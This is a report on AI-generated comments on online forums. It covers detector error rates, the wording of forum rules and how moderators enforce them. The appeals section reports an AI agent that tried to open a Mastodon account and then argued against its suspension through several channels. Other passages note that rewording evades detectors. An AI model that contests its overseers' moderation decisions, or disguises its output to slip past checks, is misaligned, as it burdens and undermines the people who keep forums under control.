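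These results are far better than those for Binoculars in Janga and Zhan's tests, but the figures for Amazon reviews are probably too favourable. For each type of text, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the best results on those same texts. Pangram's best threshold for Amazon reviews was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the AI reviews must have scored very low. A moderator who relied on Pangram's ordinary verdict would probably have missed them.

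A detector that made no mistakes on 495 human-written passages could still have a true error rate on human writing as high as about 0.6%.

Epoch AI used simple prompts to generate its AI passages, so they are reasonably similar to pasted answers. When the models imitated a particular author instead, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages. Rewording AI text also generally makes it harder to detect.

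Free detectors have become less reliable. Saha and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues used on Reddit, caught nearly all reviews written entirely by GPT-4o or an older Llama model. With newer models and more varied prompts, it caught about 70%.

The closest test to forum comments is in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two models imitate real users of Reddit and the messaging service Telegram in 17 languages. They then measured how often a detector gave a random AI message a higher score than a random human one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Fast-DetectGPT did so 62% of the time for messages under 50 characters, 67% for those of 50 to 150, and 78% for longer ones.

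A classifier that the researchers trained on similar messages did much better, with scores rising from 92% on the shortest messages to 99% on the longest. But it scored only 71% on messages from real Twitter bots, which it had not trained on. A detector's performance on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, and a forum that wants to know a detector's error rate on its own comments would have to test it on its members' old ones.

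Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) say in *Pangram 3.3* that their detector is meant for long writing in complete sentences, and warn that bullet lists, instructions and templated writing are more likely to cause false positives. This is a further problem for technical forums, where a careful human answer to a Linux question may consist almost entirely of such writing.

The length of the extract can also change the result. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram marked a 300-word section of an old essay as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. Yet Pangram marked the whole 5,000-word essay as entirely human, and when deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, it marked those as human too. He says he wrote every word, but even if he didn't, these results can't all be right.

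### AI-edited comments

Detectors are less dependable when a person wrote the first draft. Saha and colleagues took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models improve the grammar and flow without changing the content. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". They labelled the edited reviews as follows:

| Detector | AI | Mixed | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 3.1% | about 22% | 74.7% |
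| GPTZero | 3.4% | about 86% | 10.5% |

If a forum allows AI language correction, Pangram would wrongly flag about 3% of the people who use it as having had a model write their whole text. It would miss three-quarters of them on a forum that forbids such correction. The error rate also depended on the editing model. Pangram labeled 0.5% of the reviews edited by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those edited by one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

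Pangram was more consistent when the model contributed more. Saha and colleagues also asked models to expand the main points of a human review into a full review, about four times as long as the points. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these "AI", although the opinions came from a person.

A "Mixed" label doesn't prove that a forum poster used AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT and found that the "AI" label was rarely wrong. Counting "Mixed" as AI use raised Pangram's false positive rate a lot, but GPTZero's only slightly. Counting both "Mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. Epoch AI got no "Mixed" verdicts on its human passages, so the risk of mislabeling human work as "Mixed" seems to vary with the kind of writing.

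Pangram's scores are also easy to misread. Since version 3, the score has measured how much AI help a text appears to have had, so 0.6 means "moderately AI-assisted", not a 60% chance that a model wrote the text.

### Vendors' accuracy claims

Pangram says version 4 of its detector, released in July 2026, wrongly flags about one in 24,000 human-written documents and misses 0.34% of AI-generated ones. Kharisma notes that these figures are for long English texts in complete sentences, and that no one outside the company had tested the new version by early August.

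A single "accuracy" figure is even less informative, because it depends heavily on how much of the test material is AI-written (Emily, 2026, *Pangram is not an oracle*). If models wrote 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments, a program that labelled every comment human would be 95% accurate but catch none of the 50. Emily also criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that report only missed AI texts or only false positives, since a detector can reduce either error by making more of the other.

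### How many flags are wrong?

Suppose models wrote 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and a detector catches 90% of them, or 45. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10 of the 950 human comments, so 17% of its flags are wrong. If the rate is 5%, it flags about 48 human comments, and 51% of its flags are wrong. A moderator who removed every flagged comment would then remove more human comments than AI ones.

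The table shows how the result changes with the false positive rate and the number of AI comments.

| AI comments per 1,000 | False positive rate | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | about 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | about 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 5% | 45 | about 48 | 51% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 52% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 5 | 1% |

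The last two rows are for the same detector. About half its flags are wrong if it checks every comment on a forum where 1% are AI-written, which is close to the estimates for Reddit replies. Nearly all its flags are right if it checks only comments that members have reported and half of those are AI-written.

That is a good reason to check reported comments instead of the whole forum. But the estimate in the last row may be too optimistic, because members may report human comments for the same tidy, generic style that misleads the detector. The false positive rate among reported comments would then be higher than 1%.

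Checking with a second detector may help less than it seems to. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that AI texts easy for one detector to recognise tend to be easy for another, so a second detector will often miss the same AI comments as the first.

### One member, many comments

The risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each comment a person writes. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging any human-written comment. If the errors are independent, a member who has written 100 comments by hand has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). On a forum with 1,000 such members, about 630 would have one.

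A moderator could respond by waiting for several flags. With independent errors, only about 0.3% of these innocent members would collect five or more.

However, the errors probably aren't independent, because people keep their writing habits. If the detector mistakes one of a member's comments for AI, it is more likely to mistake the next. Saha and colleagues raise the same possibility for different parts of one author's paper, although they have no data to test it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) suggests that the risk differs between groups. A detector flagged 1.7% of 300-word Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.2% of those by Reddit users in general.

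Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of the comments by one in ten members and none by the rest. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%. Only about 10% of innocent members would get a false flag, instead of 63%, but nearly all of those would get at least five. The five-flag rule would therefore accuse almost 10% of innocent members instead of 0.3%. Repeated flags may therefore mean only that the detector handles that member's style badly. A moderator can check this by running the detector on the member's comments from before ChatGPT's release, if the account is old enough.

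Combining comments from the same account can still make a detector more useful. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 messages from each account, one of their classifiers ranked a bot above a human about 97% of the time. This result came from the Twitter data, where the bots had given themselves away in their messages, so ordinary users who post AI replies may be harder to identify.

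### What can a score justify?

A high score is enough reason for a closer look. Even though half the flags are wrong in the 1,000-comment example, the moderator has to read only about 92 comments to find 45 of the 50 AI ones. Software is also much cheaper than expert readers. The Decoder gives Pangram 4's price as $0.05 per 100 words, so checking 10,000 comments of 100 words each would cost $500, compared with $100,000 for the five-reader panel in Russell and colleagues' study.

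A public label needs better evidence, because readers will take it as a statement about the author. Labeling long posts is reasonable if the false positive rate is well below 1% and authors can dispute the result. Short comments are poorly suited to labeling. Under its *LLM-use policy* (2026), the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, applies automatic labels to posts but not to comments.

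Removal should normally require evidence besides the detector's score, such as an invented setting, a leftover chatbot remark, or an answer that ignores the question. At a 1% false positive rate, removing everything the detector flags would delete about 10 human comments for every 45 AI ones. A forum that accepts this loss should at least make it easy for members to get their comments back.

A detector's score alone can't justify a ban. Janga and Zhan recommend against basing any decision about an individual only on a detector's result for a short text. Trokhymovych and colleagues say moderators shouldn't use their classifiers for automatic bans, and Emi and Spero, who sell a detector, strongly discourage relying on theirs alone to judge academic misconduct. A moderator considering a ban needs evidence that doesn't depend on the member's writing style, such as an admission or five long replies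 to different people in ten minutes.

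## What do the rules against AI writing say?

The strictest forums forbid members to use a model even to edit comments they wrote themselves, while the most lenient allow any useful comment, however it was written. Most forums fall in between. Few of these want members to paste in whole answers from a chatbot, so their rules differ mainly in how they treat editing and translation.

### Bans that cover editing

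Hacker News banned AI-generated comments for years before it had a written rule against them. The moderator dang told members in December 2022, and again in 2025, that the site had never allowed such comments. He was reluctant to add the ban to the site's guidelines. He wrote that it arguably followed from the existing guidelines, that AI was "still a pretty fuzzy area", and that members were handling the problem well. He also reminded them that the guidelines are not a complete list of what the site forbids.

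While the ban was unwritten, a newcomer could read the guidelines carefully and never learn of it. In December 2025, members were still debating in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* whether the site should bar pasted AI answers that were labeled as such, so the ban can't have been clear to everyone.

In March 2026 the Hacker News moderators wrote the ban down and broadened it. The guidelines now include the line "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The member usefulposter submitted the change as a story, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, which had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments about a day later. The points suggest the rule was popular, though members also vote for stories they want to argue about.

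The ban on AI-edited comments was the larger change, because dang's 2025 statement had mentioned only generated comments and bots. The guidelines don't define "AI-edited", and the line makes no exception for spelling, grammar or translation. Read literally, it bans even a comment whose punctuation was corrected by a chatbot. The second sentence is the only reason given. The line appears among other short pieces of advice about comments, such as not to be curmudgeonly, and it doesn't cover the articles members link to.

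Some larger sites have similarly broad rules. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Stack Overflow bars both AI-generated and AI-assisted text everywhere except in members' profiles. Yelp, where customers review restaurants and other businesses, forbids them to use AI even to revise a review. This goes further than the testimony objection requires, since a reviewer who ate at the restaurant is still reporting their own experience if a model corrects the spelling. Yelp may forbid all AI help because that is easier than telling polished reviews from invented ones.

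The German-language Wikipedia also bars text that a model has edited, as The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports. The ban covers articles and their discussion pages. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, and to translate from other language editions if they check the whole translation. Supporters wanted Wikipedia to stand out as a project written by people, and they worried about invented facts.

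The ban passed by 208 votes to 108 in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The 65.8% in favour was just under the two-thirds majority that several opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should need. Even some supporters thought it excessive to include discussion pages. Invented facts do less damage there than in an article, and the main argument for including these pages is that people want to talk to other people.

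### Bans that allow translation

The moderators of the NixOS forum tell members not to "use LLMs to compose the content of posts", with two exceptions. Members may post an LLM translation if they name the tool, and the moderators ask them to include the original text. They may also quote an LLM in a post that is mostly their own writing, if they mark the quotation and name the tool. The rule covers replies too, since every reply on Discourse is a post. The moderators apparently wrote it in 2026, since one of their examples mentions NixOS 26.05.

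Several of the examples concern Boilr, an imaginary program for frying eggs on a computer's graphics chip. The moderators allow a post in which a member announces Boilr in a few sentences, links to it, and adds that Claude helped write the program. They don't allow a post that includes the link and twenty paragraphs of Claude's output. They also don't allow the member to put the same twenty paragraphs in quotation blocks and add "Checkmate, mods!", because the quotation exception covers only a few lines that the member wants to discuss.

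One member pointed out that the permitted announcement mentions Claude only at the end, and asked why a longer post that did the same had broken the policy. A moderator replied that the permitted example is short enough to take in at a glance, whereas a reader with no interest in AI-written software could spend minutes on the longer post before finding out that the software was AI-written. The moderator added that "these rules aren't laws" and that this one was about respecting each other's time.

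The moderators also explain why they don't just ask members to disclose AI use. Nixpkgs, the collection of software packages behind NixOS, allows more AI output as long as contributors disclose it. The moderators accept an argument for that policy, because the purpose of code is the feature or fix it provides, but they consider help from people to be part of the forum's purpose. They also object that pasted AI answers are redundant, and think these answers would make the forum less valuable even if labeled. A member whose backups have failed might disagree and care only whether the answer works.

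The forum for the Julia programming language has a shorter rule that sounds stricter. *Updates to the site guidelines, especially regarding gen-AI* announces a new line, "Don't post generative AI outputs", with an exception for "direct" translation and minor editing. The rule applies to what members write on the forum, not to their code.

However, the moderator who announced the line says the guidelines are aids to judgment, not "hard and fast" rules. Using AI is "just fine" if the result reads as though a person wrote it and adds something relevant and concise. The moderator says this changes little because the forum was already removing AI output that was long-winded or added nothing to the conversation. The update also renames the spam flag "Spam or Generative AI" so members can report verbose AI text directly.

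Julia's rule is therefore partly about quality. It is easier to apply than a strict ban, since moderators don't have to prove whether AI wrote a short, helpful reply. But it favours members who are good at hiding their use of AI. If two people pasted equally poor answers, the one who had asked the model for a casual style would be less likely to be flagged.

The English-language Wikipedia has separate rules for articles and for talk pages (discussion pages). The article rule is newer and stricter, and it got more attention. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the March 2026 guideline bars model-generated content from new and existing articles. The previous version only barred editors from generating whole articles from scratch, and neither version covers comments.

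*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) quotes a Wikipedia guideline that lets editors cross out or collapse talk page comments that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by a model. Collapsing hides a comment behind a heading that readers can click. Editors may also close a formal discussion early if a generated comment has made it irrelevant or disruptive. Bjork-James adds that they can reopen a topic once the person who started it explains the idea in their own words.

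This still seems to have been the position in June 2026. Wikipedia's page on large language models, which is an explanation rather than a binding rule, describes the same consequences and adds that repeated misuse may lead to a block or ban. Because Wikipedia makes decisions through discussion, the page treats comments as useless if they "do not represent an actual person's thoughts".

People who aren't fluent in English may use a model to check their grammar or translate unfamiliar words. The page recommends a grammar checker or an ordinary translation tool instead, because a chatbot might change what a comment means. It warns that translation tools also make mistakes, sometimes serious ones.

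This rule is more cautious than the others because it lets editors hide only comments that are "obviously" AI-generated. Generating a comment is still wrong even if nobody notices. The limit protects people who naturally write like a chatbot, but it also leaves well-disguised AI comments in place.

### Marked blocks and labels

LessWrong first tried to regulate how much work members put in. In early 2025, its moderators asked established members who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or six minutes on a 300-word comment. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read the text nearly five times, or to read it twice and make some changes. Members also had to vouch for the whole text, leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand, and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". First-time writers could not submit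 any AI text.

This rule deals directly with the effort objection, but nobody can see how long a member spent on a comment. Moderators could see the style. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they admit that the style condition amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently against new members and "very inconsistently" against existing ones.

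In March 2026 they replaced the time limit with a rule about marking. A member may include AI text, but it must go in a visibly different block with the model's name at the top, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The rule applies to three kinds of text:

- text that a model wrote
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited
- text that a person wrote and a model then edited substantially.

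Code doesn't need a block, and neither does a person's own text that AI has lightly edited. Members may also use facts, examples and arguments they found with a model's help, but if they borrow the model's wording, the text no longer counts as theirs.

In a footnote to the word "substantially", the moderators write "We'll know it when we see it." A moderator explained more precisely in the comments that changing a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy editing.

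Neel Nanda asked about a case the rule did not address. He dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose that resembles his earlier writing, and then edits the result. A moderator replied that dictation was different and that Nanda needed no block if the editing afterwards was light. The moderators also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and let members leave out the blocks if they stood behind every claim. Members who ask may therefore get a milder answer than the written rule suggests.

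The moderators' main reason for the rule is that readers should be able to treat unmarked text as the author's testimony. One moderator partly disagreed, and thought it mattered more that anyone who posts a sentence implicitly vouches that it is worth reading, whether or not it expresses an opinion. This moderator also wanted the blocks of AI text to look like quotations, so that people skimming wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words.

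LessWrong's rule for autonomous agents has not changed since 2025. An agent may help write a post, but a person must put substantial thought into it, vouch for it, and be its main author. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

The EA Forum's first rule, from May 2026, required members who had a model write much of a post to say so at the top. One member objected that the first line of an essay should draw readers in. A moderator replied that the notice was for readers, who might otherwise be halfway through before learning that a model had written the text. The moderator also acknowledged wanting to make AI drafting slightly less appealing.

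Another member compared the notice to the list of ingredients on a food packet. Someone replied that readers, unlike shoppers who can't see what is in their food, can see every word of a post and judge it for themselves. This reply answers readers who want only sound arguments, but it doesn't answer the testimony objection.

On 3 July the moderators of the EA Forum dropped the requirement because some members disclosed too much and others too little. Software now scans each post and may give it one of three labels: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors who disagree with the result can ask the moderators to review it.

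Comments and "quick takes", the forum's short, informal posts, don't get labels. The moderators say only that they would appreciate disclosure. Their older rule against spam still applies, though. As an example, they say they would ban a member who tried to improve their reputation by feeding popular posts into a model and asking it to write thoughtful replies.

The moderators call their policy "liberal". They rejected a ban because some authors find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also decided against leaving everything to votes. They explain that many AI posts look worth reading, but when readers look closer they find only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none.

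Several sites in the Stack Exchange network also require attribution. *UQ* (2025), a paper about testing models on unanswered questions, lists some of the network's rules as of August 2025. The statistics, physics, history, cryptography and puzzle sites allowed AI text with proper references, while Stack Overflow banned it. On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, moderators would probably delete a post if they judged its mathematics to be AI-generated, and the author would lose any reputation points earned from it. The same company runs all these sites and has left the decision to each community.

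### Judging quality alone

A forum can also judge posts by their quality, whether or not AI wrote them. In a debate about AI spam on one cryptocurrency project's forum, a participant described the proposed ban as little more than a reminder of the existing rule against low-quality posts. This participant considered high-quality AI text acceptable but expected few posts to meet the standard. Another wanted to allow automatic translation if it kept the meaning reasonably intact.

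The proposal's one allowance for AI was that anyone who posted a poor AI-generated post would get a warning first and a ban only for repeating it, because such a post can look much like an honest one by a very confused person.

### The rules side by side

The table runs roughly from the strictest rule to the loosest.

| Forum | Barred | Allowed | Covers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
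| Hacker News | generated and AI-edited comments | no stated exceptions | comments | the site is for conversation between people |
| German Wikipedia | text that a model created or edited | spelling and grammar fixes, checked translations from other editions | articles and discussion pages | a project written by people, without invented facts |
| NixOS | posts that a model composed | translation with the tool named, short attributed quotations | opening posts and replies | members come for help from people |
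| Julia | AI output | direct translation, minor editing | opening posts and replies | posts should be concise and add something |
| English Wikipedia talk pages | generated comments, though editors may hide only obvious ones | refining one's own ideas | comments | decisions depend on what people think |
| LessWrong | unmarked AI text | AI text in marked blocks, light editing | posts and comments | unmarked text should be the author's testimony |
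| EA Forum | spam, whether or not a model wrote it | AI text, with automatic labels on posts | labels cover posts only | readers can decide what to read |
| Cryptocurrency forum (proposal) | low-quality posts | any useful post | opening posts and replies | bad posts are the problem |

Hacker News comes first because it makes no exception for people who use a model to express their own ideas. NixOS and Julia forbid pasted AI answers just as firmly, so the order would change if it were based only on how each forum treats those.

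### A reply translated from Portuguese

Suppose a woman in Lisbon sees the question about the backup script that fails on Sundays. She once had the same problem, so she writes a short reply in Portuguese that begins "Acho que o problema é o `%w`" ("I think the problem is the `%w`") and suggests `%u` instead. She asks a chatbot to translate the reply into English and make it sound natural. The English version begins "The issue stems from `%w`", which leaves out "I think". The advice is correct and the idea is hers, but the model wrote all of the English.

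The reply breaks Hacker News's rule because making it sound natural is AI editing. Whether a plain translation would break the rule is less clear, since the guidelines don't mention translation. It could count as a generated comment or as her own comment in another language. She could avoid the question only by writing in English herself. Stack Overflow's ban on AI-assisted text would also rule out the edited reply.

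The German Wikipedia would be nearly as strict about a similar comment translated into German. Its translation exception is meant for material from other language editions, and the smoothing goes beyond spelling and grammar. She would probably not lose her account, because the policy allows a block only when the evidence is very clear.

NixOS would accept the translation if she named the chatbot. She should also include the Portuguese text. One moderator explained that the original lets readers see what the model contributed. Here, anyone who knows Portuguese could notice that "acho que" ("I think") is missing from the translation. The exception for translations doesn't mention smoothing the wording, so a plain translation would be safer.

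Julia's moderators would probably not object, because the reply is short and relevant, and the translation smooths it only slightly. But a translation that drops the writer's doubt isn't quite "direct".

A comparable comment on an English Wikipedia talk page would also be acceptable, because the model only refined her idea, though the advice there would be to use a translation tool instead of a chatbot. If the chatbot had added a cheerful opening and a summary, editors might consider the comment obviously AI-generated and collapse it.

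LessWrong is the hardest case. Its rule doesn't mention translation, but a model that replaces every sentence has done far more than light editing, so the reply seems to belong in a marked block. However, a moderator treated dictation more leniently than the written rule suggests, and translation is similar because the thoughts and their order come from the author, so she would have to ask the moderators. The missing "I think" is the kind of change they worry about, because it makes her sound more certain than she was.

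She could post the comment on the EA Forum without a label, though a short note about the translation would be courteous. If she turned it into a full post, the software might label it. Under the cryptocurrency forum's proposal, the reply would stay because it solves the problem.

Almost every forum would forbid or restrict the pasted reply to the same question, with its five generic bullets. Hacker News, NixOS and Julia forbid it, Wikipedia's editors could collapse a similar comment, and LessWrong would require it to be in a block labelled with the model's name. A moderator who looked only at quality would remove it because it is useless. The EA Forum might leave it up if the member wasn't posting such replies to build a reputation. Forums with very different rules therefore largely agree about low-effort replies, and the wording of a rule matters most to people who use AI with some care.

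### How common are AI rules on Reddit?

Eight rules are too few to show what forums usually do, but Reddit provides a much larger sample because each subreddit writes its own rules. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) collected these rules in July 2023 and November 2024 and compared 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections. The researchers used a model to pick out the rules about AI, after revising its instructions until its results closely matched their own on samples they had read.

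| Subreddits in both collections | With an AI rule, July 2023 | With an AI rule, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| The largest 1% (2,278) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with an AI rule more than doubled in 16 months, but still only 1.2% of those in the comparison had one. Most subreddits are tiny, and fewer than a third of those compared published any rules at all. In the full November 2024 collection, subreddits without rules had a median of 90 subscribers, while those with an AI rule had a median of 5,783. Among subreddits that published rules, about 4% had one about AI. The share among the largest communities is probably closer to what a typical Reddit user encounters.

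These figures are two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count. If AI rules had kept spreading at the same rate, about half of the largest subreddits would have one by late 2026, but growth may have slowed once the communities with the worst problems had written their rules.

Lloyd and colleagues also sorted 4,458 AI rules by what they required. About 55% banned AI outright, 24% banned it with exceptions, and 18% required disclosure. A rule could fall into more than one group. About 19% explicitly allowed some use of AI. For example, one community accepts AI-written salsa recipes from members who make the salsa and post a real photograph of it.

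Only 16% of the rules mentioned editing or assistance, while 54% mentioned generating or creating. Most of these communities therefore had not said whether members could use a model to correct a comment. Hacker News went further on this point than most subreddits had by late 2024.

The most common reason was low quality, mentioned in 13% of the rules, followed by inauthentic content (12%), low effort (11%) and a lack of originality (7%). Spam and ethics each appeared in about 3%, and inaccuracy in fewer than 1%. The shares for all the reasons on the researchers' list add up to 57%, so at least 43% of the rules gave none of them. Many of these just tell members not to post AI content.

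These reasons are a poor guide to why people object to AI-generated replies, because so many of the rules are about pictures. About 57% of the rules mentioned images or art, and fewer than 7% specifically mentioned text, although a general ban on "AI content" covers both. "Inauthentic" usually meant a doctored photograph. Celebrity communities made up 18% of the subreddits with AI rules, and almost half of their rules cited inauthenticity. By a rough calculation, they account for about three-quarters of all the rules that cited it. The moderators whom Lloyd's team interviewed in 2023, however, were mostly worried about text.

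A community without a rule against AI doesn't necessarily welcome it. Lloyd and colleagues think that moderators tend to write rules after members disagree about something, and that close-knit groups may manage without them. Emotional support communities had fewer AI rules than others. La Cava and colleagues found very little AI text in two such communities, so moderators there may have had little reason to write a rule. The count also covers only each subreddit's rules list, so it misses rules announced in a discussion or on a separate page.

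The study also doesn't count general rules about bots as AI rules. For example, the moderators of r/MealPrepSunday, where people share meals they have cooked for the week, banned all bots except those that provided "exceptional value", which is a test of quality.

Rules differ even among communities about AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) reports that r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, and that r/aiArt forbids members to question whether somebody used AI to make a picture. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their relationships with chatbots, requires posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025).

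## How are the rules enforced, and when is an account banned?

Moderators usually ban bots and spammers as soon as they identify them, but they usually warn members with a good record first. Several programs and people may check a suspected reply before anyone decides what to do, and they don't all have the same evidence. The steps below use the reply to the Sunday question as an example, though few forums would take it through all of them.

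### From posting to removal

Two automatic filters can stop a new comment on Reddit. AutoModerator applies rules written by a subreddit's volunteer moderators, such as removing any comment that contains a certain word. Reddit also runs a site-wide spam filter, and moderators normally see only that it has removed something.

A fault in about 2021 gave one volunteer a closer look at Reddit's spam filter. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reproduces an entry from the filter's log, apparently with the names changed. Little of the entry concerns the comment's wording. The comment had a spam score of about 0.73, and its author's account was less than an hour and a half old, with a karma of −1 and four reports against it. The entry also lists the account's email provider, internet provider, browser and language settings.

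Reddit has changed its systems since then, but a filter that works this way would be much more likely to remove the Sunday reply if it came from a ninety-minute-old account than from a five-year-old one, because the text contains no links or forbidden words.

Some forums have a person check newcomers. On the EA Forum, moderators review each new member's first post or comment. They allow most posts that aren't spam onto the front page, move a minority to the poster's "personal blog", where fewer people see them, and ban anyone who posts clear spam. This review would probably catch the Sunday reply if it were an account's first comment. A spammer could get past it by writing one decent comment by hand.

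If the reply gets through, readers can flag it. On a Discourse forum such as NixOS's, one established member's spam flag is enough to hide a newcomer's reply until a moderator looks at it. On Hacker News, a moderator can't tell from a flag whether the member found a comment rude, wrong or AI-written. dang said he expected to add a list of flag reasons, which would solve this and let the site count how often members suspect AI. It is unclear whether he has added it.

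A moderator, who on Reddit is a subreddit volunteer, then checks the account. If it has answered four other questions in the past ten minutes, including one about printing on Tuesdays, the pace alone suggests that the replies are AI-generated, and the moderator has little need to study the wording.

A poster's own explanation may not help moderators much. The moderators of the EA Forum once required authors to disclose AI writing, and found that some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. They used an internal Pangram scan to decide which posts needed a disclosure and describe it as "remarkably accurate", but they give no error counts.

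Moderators usually remove a post when they are convinced it breaks the rules, but not always. The EA Forum gives the example of a member who has a model turn bullet points into a post and publishes it unedited. If the post is bad, moderators move it to the member's personal blog. The author keeps the post and the account, but the post no longer appears on the front page.

### Why some members get a warning and others a ban

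The EA Forum would ban a member who used an AI model to write replies to popular posts to gain a reputation, because its moderators consider this spam.

A model wrote the text in both examples, and the replies could well be better than the post. But the person behind the bad post had some points to make, while the member collecting karma had nothing to say about any of the posts and would have replied to whichever ones were popular. It makes sense to call those replies spam because, like advertisements, they exist to benefit the account that posts them.

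A moderator can't tell from one thoughtful AI-generated reply whether its poster wants karma or wants to help. Thirty such replies, all under the week's most popular posts, are much stronger evidence that the poster wants karma, especially if they never answer anyone who responds.

Other forums draw a similar line. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a member of a small hobby forum says that the most blatant AI posts there are essentially spam, so the moderators delete them and ban the accounts. In other cases they "remonstrate", publicly or privately, and sometimes delete the post. On the support forum for the Discourse software, somebody asked about the rules on writing whole topics with AI and learned that the forum had banned a user for it the day before. The reply explained that spam was unwelcome, "either organic or synthetic" (*Rules Surrounding Writing Topics using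 AI*). The developers of Discourse don't impose this rule on other forums that use their software, so each forum's moderators set their own.

The difference exists because a warning works only if somebody reads it and cares about staying. A simple bot account may have nobody reading its messages, and a spammer already knows that spam is forbidden, so warning either of them gives them time to post more.

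A ban interrupts a spammer's posting, but replacing the account costs little. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found a seller offering new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents each and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. At those prices the threat of a ban deters almost no one, so moderators gain more from acting quickly than from threatening severe penalties.

A ban does more harm to both the member and the forum when the member is established. Suppose moderators suspect ten regular members of pasting AI answers and are right about eight, six of whom would stop if asked. Banning all ten would get rid of the two who wouldn't stop, but the forum would also lose six people who would have stopped and two who had done nothing wrong. If the moderators warn all ten instead, the two innocent members get an irritating message, and the moderators can later ban the two who carry on.

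A warning therefore also helps moderators learn what kind of user they are dealing with. Someone who ignores it can end up being treated like the spammer.

This approach is hardest on newcomers. A new member who pastes one chatbot answer in good faith looks a lot like a spammer, and may be banned for something that would get a regular member a friendly note. The uneven enforcement of LessWrong's old rule fits this pattern. A moderator with only one post to judge by can't do much better, though a short message before the ban would give an honest newcomer a chance to respond.

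### Appeals, including one from an AI agent

Appeals often go to the same team that made the decision. On the EA Forum, for example, authors dispute an AI label by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post. They can also check the label before publishing, because saving a draft runs the scan. Hacker News gives ordinary members some say in reversing decisions by letting them vouch for a hidden comment.

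These procedures assume that a person is appealing. In September 2026, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh Mastodon server Toot Wales, complained of being "rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that had tried to create an account and then appealed its suspension. The agent wrote, "I believe I was compliant with your policies," and denied doing four things the policy prohibited, including automated hashtag posting and mirroring content from elsewhere. It also emailed the server's help line. The administrator called this "a stupid world" and gave no sign of being persuaded.

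jaz doesn't explain how to tell an agent's appeal from one that a person wrote with a chatbot. If it was an agent, the case weakens one of the reasons for banning bots without a warning, since this one evidently did read its messages. But an agent that reads a warning may respond by arguing with it.

Appeals raise the same problem of effort as the replies. Writing one used to take long enough to discourage at least some people with a hopeless case. An AI agent can write one in seconds and send it through every available channel, and the administrator still has to read it.

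The agent may have been right about the wording. All four activities it listed involve copying or automatically distributing material, so an agent that writes original posts might not be doing any of them. This is a good argument for leaving moderators some discretion, as NixOS and Hacker News do. If a forum tried to list every forbidden use of AI, agents and people using chatbots could look for gaps in the list.

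### How much work this makes for moderators

Most of the evidence on workload comes from moderators' own descriptions. The fifteen moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 used slow and often inaccurate methods to spot AI text. They limited the disruption somewhat by discussing with their members what was acceptable. Explaining a rule once to everyone takes less time than explaining it to each person who breaks it.

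Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all post and comment removals on Reddit between July and December 2025, according to Bloomberg. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many removals involved AI. It also combines comments that moderators read and removed with those that AutoModerator removed under their rules.

Even a moderate number of suspected replies can be too much for a small team. Suppose members flag 40 comments a day as possible AI text, and a moderator needs four minutes to read each one, look at the thread and go through the member's recent posts. That takes two hours and forty minutes a day. If half the flagged comments turn out to be human, an hour and twenty minutes of that goes to checking members who did nothing wrong. Clearer flags would reduce the total, as would a tool that collected the account's recent posts in one place.

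In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, one moderator describes a growing number of mostly new members who used AI to reply and to start topics that read "more like a thesis than communication". Dealing with them took the small moderation team a lot of time. Some resented being corrected, and the exchanges became unpleasant.

### Tools that share the work
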